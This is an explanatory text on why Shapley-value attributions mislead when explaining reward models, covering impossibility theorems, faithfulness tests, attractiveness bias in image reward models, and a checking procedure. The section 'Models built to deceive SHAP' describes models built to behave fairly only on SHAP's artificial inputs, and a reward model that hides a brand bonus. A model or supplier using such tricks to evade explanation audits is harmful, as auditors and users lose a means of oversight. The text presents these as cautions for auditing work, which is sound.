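Replacing a removed feature with a value chosen independently of the remaining features often gives the model an impossible input. For example, a model might have three features, the third always being the product of the other two. Keeping the first two and drawing the third at random almost always breaks this relationship, and training gave the model no information about such inputs.

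When removed features are replaced with content that fits the remaining ones, each feature's share of the score depends on how the input is divided into features. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point when an answer contains both "not" and "helpful". If each word is one feature, each gets 0.5. If the tokenizer instead splits "helpful" into "help" and "ful", and the language model that fills the gaps can always restore one half from the other, "not" gets 0.67 and "help" and "ful" get 0.17 each. The share of "not" rises by a third even though the text and its score are the same.

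Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. Some uses of reward models may qualify, such as deleting whole sentences to predict the effect of an editor's cuts. The objection applies much more strongly to treating the values as each word's contribution to the score regardless of how the word is removed.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) prove that even exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features larger shares than relevant ones, and can give relevant features a share of zero. *A Refutation* calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the output and has no unnecessary members.

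The Shapley value can give a share to an irrelevant feature. Suppose a device outputs 1 if switch A or switch B is on, and that A is on and B is off. A alone guarantees the output, so B is irrelevant. But if removing a switch means averaging over its two positions, the Shapley value is +0.375 for A and −0.125 for B. B's share reflects the fact that an output of 1 is less likely when B is off and the position of A is unknown, so whether the share is misleading depends on the reader's question. Irreducible rules also suit a reward model poorly, because almost any change in wording moves the score slightly, and a rule that guarantees the exact score would have to include nearly every word.

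### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution. It considers a user who sees only the attribution for an input x and wants to know how the model's output f changes when feature j changes by at most δ.

The result applies to attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

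- *Complete*: for every model, input and baseline distribution, the shares add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution.
- *Linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's share is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

It also requires two assumptions:

1. Feature j can take any value in some interval that contains the whole range from x_j − δ to x_j + δ and extends beyond it at both ends. The baseline distribution gives a positive probability to the part of the interval outside that range.
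2. The class of possible models is rich enough to continue the local behavior in sufficiently many piecewise linear ways outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

For any two candidate behaviors near x, a user who relies only on the attribution cannot be sure of telling them apart better than by random guessing. This is a worst-case result, because the user's method has to work for every model in the class that shows either behavior.

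Suppose brightness is the only feature, and two reward models both give a black baseline picture a score of 0 and the actual picture, with a brightness of 0.6, a score of 1. Completeness then fixes brightness's share at 1 in both models. But one model's score might rise steadily with brightness, while the other's might peak at 0.5 and then fall. Brightening the picture would raise the first model's score and lower the second's, even though brightness has the same share in both.

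A unit that a method only keeps or removes has two possible values, so it doesn't meet the first assumption. Shapley values can be ambiguous for such units too. In the red car example, the word "red" has the same Shapley value of 0.3 in Models A and B, but removing it lowers the score by 1.2 in Model A and by only 0.3 in Model B.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular attribution could still be informative, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. Nguyen argues that the theorem covers fewer cases than it seems to. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, the choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path used by integrated gradients. With 50 steps, the median error in the total of the attributions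 was 121 percent, so the method was not complete and the theorem did not apply. However, losing completeness doesn't by itself make an attribution more informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model as many times as needed to answer it. This is often easy with a reward model. To find out whether a longer greeting would raise the score, a developer can lengthen the greeting and score the new answer.

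### Models built to deceive SHAP

Off-distribution inputs also let a model's builder deliberately mislead people who rely on the explanations. Kumar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on a protected attribute in real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. KernelSHAP's explanations then made the models look fair.

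A supplier could do the same with a reward model. Suppose the model adds 2 points to any answer that names a certain brand, unless it detects a gap in the text. In a 20-word answer, only the full set of words earns the bonus, so the Shapley value gives each word 0.1 points of it and the brand name doesn't stand out. If a tester replaces the brand with a competitor's name in the complete answer, the score falls by 2 points. Developers have less reason to suspect deception in their own models, but a reward model that simply reacts badly to gaps could hide part of a word's effect in the same way.

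### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, combine several of these concerns in a definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of permitted changes to the input, and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

- *Agreement*: for every permitted change, the effect predicted from the shares differs from the actual effect by at most ξ.
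- *Validity*: the model's training included the kinds of input that these changes produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Exact Shapley values can fail the agreement condition. In the guidebook example with deletion, their prediction for the answer without "not" is off by 0.83, so the attribution fails if ξ is 0.5. Leave-one-out effects predict every single-word removal exactly but do badly on pairs. They predict that removing both "not" and "helpful" will raise the score by 1.0, but it falls by 0.4. An attribution can therefore be faithful for one set of changes and not for another.

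Most common masking rules fail the validity test for reward models because the models weren't trained on masked inputs. To pass the test with masked inputs, a model would have to be retrained on preference data that includes masked answers or images. The attributions would then describe the retrained model, which may not behave like the original.

A less demanding way to meet the condition is to make only edits that leave a complete answer or picture, similar to those the annotators compared. These controlled edits change one property and as little else as possible.

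### Edited faces

The largest experiment of this kind on image reward models is in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett. They took 100 photographs of faces and used a diffusion-based image editor to change 40 attributes, such as age, nose shape and attractiveness, one at a time. Four edits of random strength per attribute and photograph gave 16,000 pictures. They scored each picture with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the score.

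| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for every reward model except ImageReward, where it ranked fourth. It was not among the five strongest correlates for plain CLIP, so the pattern probably comes from training on human preferences.

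The correlations don't show how many points attractiveness adds to a score, and an edit that makes a face more attractive could also make it look younger or change the quality of the picture. To check for differences in quality, Mannering and colleagues scored real photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models whose training data included real photographs. The correlation with attractiveness was lower but still positive, at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

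They also gave three image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With PixArt-α, raising the score overrode the prompt, and the average attractiveness, as estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

A region map of one of these pictures could correctly mark the face but could not identify attractiveness as the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a portrait scores 8, a version with a less attractive face scores 7, and either one scores 4 with the face blurred. If we treat the face as one unit and hold the background fixed, the face gets 4 points in the first picture and 3 in the second, so both maps highlight it. Comparing the maps shows that the face accounts for the 1-point difference, but not whether the reason is age, symmetry, makeup or sharpness, because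 blurring removes all of these together.

Knowing that a property affects the score also lets researchers correct for it. Mannering and colleagues fitted a simple adjustment that subtracts the effect of estimated attractiveness from the score. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09.

In a study with 47 participants, people also tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when they were told to judge only image quality and both pictures were real photographs. The bias therefore doesn't mean that the reward models predict people badly.

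### One-word answers and rewritten answers

For text, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided masking by scoring one-word answers. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 256,000 scores for each Gemma-based model and 128,000 for each Llama 3-based model.

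Even two models from the same developer differed greatly. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to words such as "freedom" and "life". One model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the other's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data.

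The search also found properties that word shares alone would not reveal. More common words got higher scores in eight of the ten models, and in five of them the effect remained after controlling for how positive each word was. A positive share for "love" could therefore come partly from how common the word is. Scores for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever" were also not simply opposites, since many tokens scored low for both questions and noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored high for both.

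The method covers every possible token, but only as a complete answer, so it can't show the effect of "not" in "not very helpful", which depends on the other words. Many of the tokens, such as code fragments, are also answers that annotators would rarely have judged.

Contrastive explanations work with longer answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) takes a comparison between two answers and generates versions of it that differ in high-level qualities used to evaluate answers. A version that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

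For example, suppose a reward model gives "Great question! Boil it for eight minutes." a score of 2.0 and another answer a score of 1.5. Replacing "Great question!" with "Here is the answer." lowers the first score to 1.7, which is still higher than the second. Replacing only "for eight minutes" with "for a while" lowers it to 0.3, which reverses the preference. The preference therefore depends on the specific time but not on the praise.

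The paper acknowledges that its method may not find a counterfactual for every comparison, and that the rewriting process could miss the property that matters because it isn't linked closely enough to the reward model. Rewriting can also change several things at once, such as tone and length, so a developer has to read the new versions before drawing conclusions from their scores.

Testing an edit requires a guess about which words or image regions might matter. An attribution covers all of them without a guess, so it makes sense to use attributions to find candidates and edits to test them. If the two methods give different results for a change someone plans to make, the score of the edited answer is the better guide.

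### Checking an attribution before relying on it

A developer can combine these tests into a short procedure:

1. Write down the question, including the change to the input that the attribution should predict, and choose the units and masking rule to fit it.
2. Add a known bonus to the scoring function and confirm that the shares change by the right amounts.
3. Repeat the estimate with new random sets, or with a different partition tree, until the shares vary by less than the differences that matter.
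4. Recompute the shares with a second masking rule, and set aside any unit whose share changes sign.
5. Remove a few dozen random combinations of units with a third masking rule, and compare the predicted drops with the actual ones. Do the same with the shares shuffled among the units, which should give clearly worse predictions.
6. For the units that matter most, edit one property at a time in complete answers or pictures, and repeat the edits on many prompts.
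7. Use the shares only for the kinds of change they predicted well. For anything else, make the change and score the result.

Computing exact shares for a ten-sentence answer under two masking rules requires 2,048 scores, which takes about two seconds at 1,000 scores a second. Writing good edits takes much longer, so it makes sense to write them only after the attribution has passed the automatic checks.
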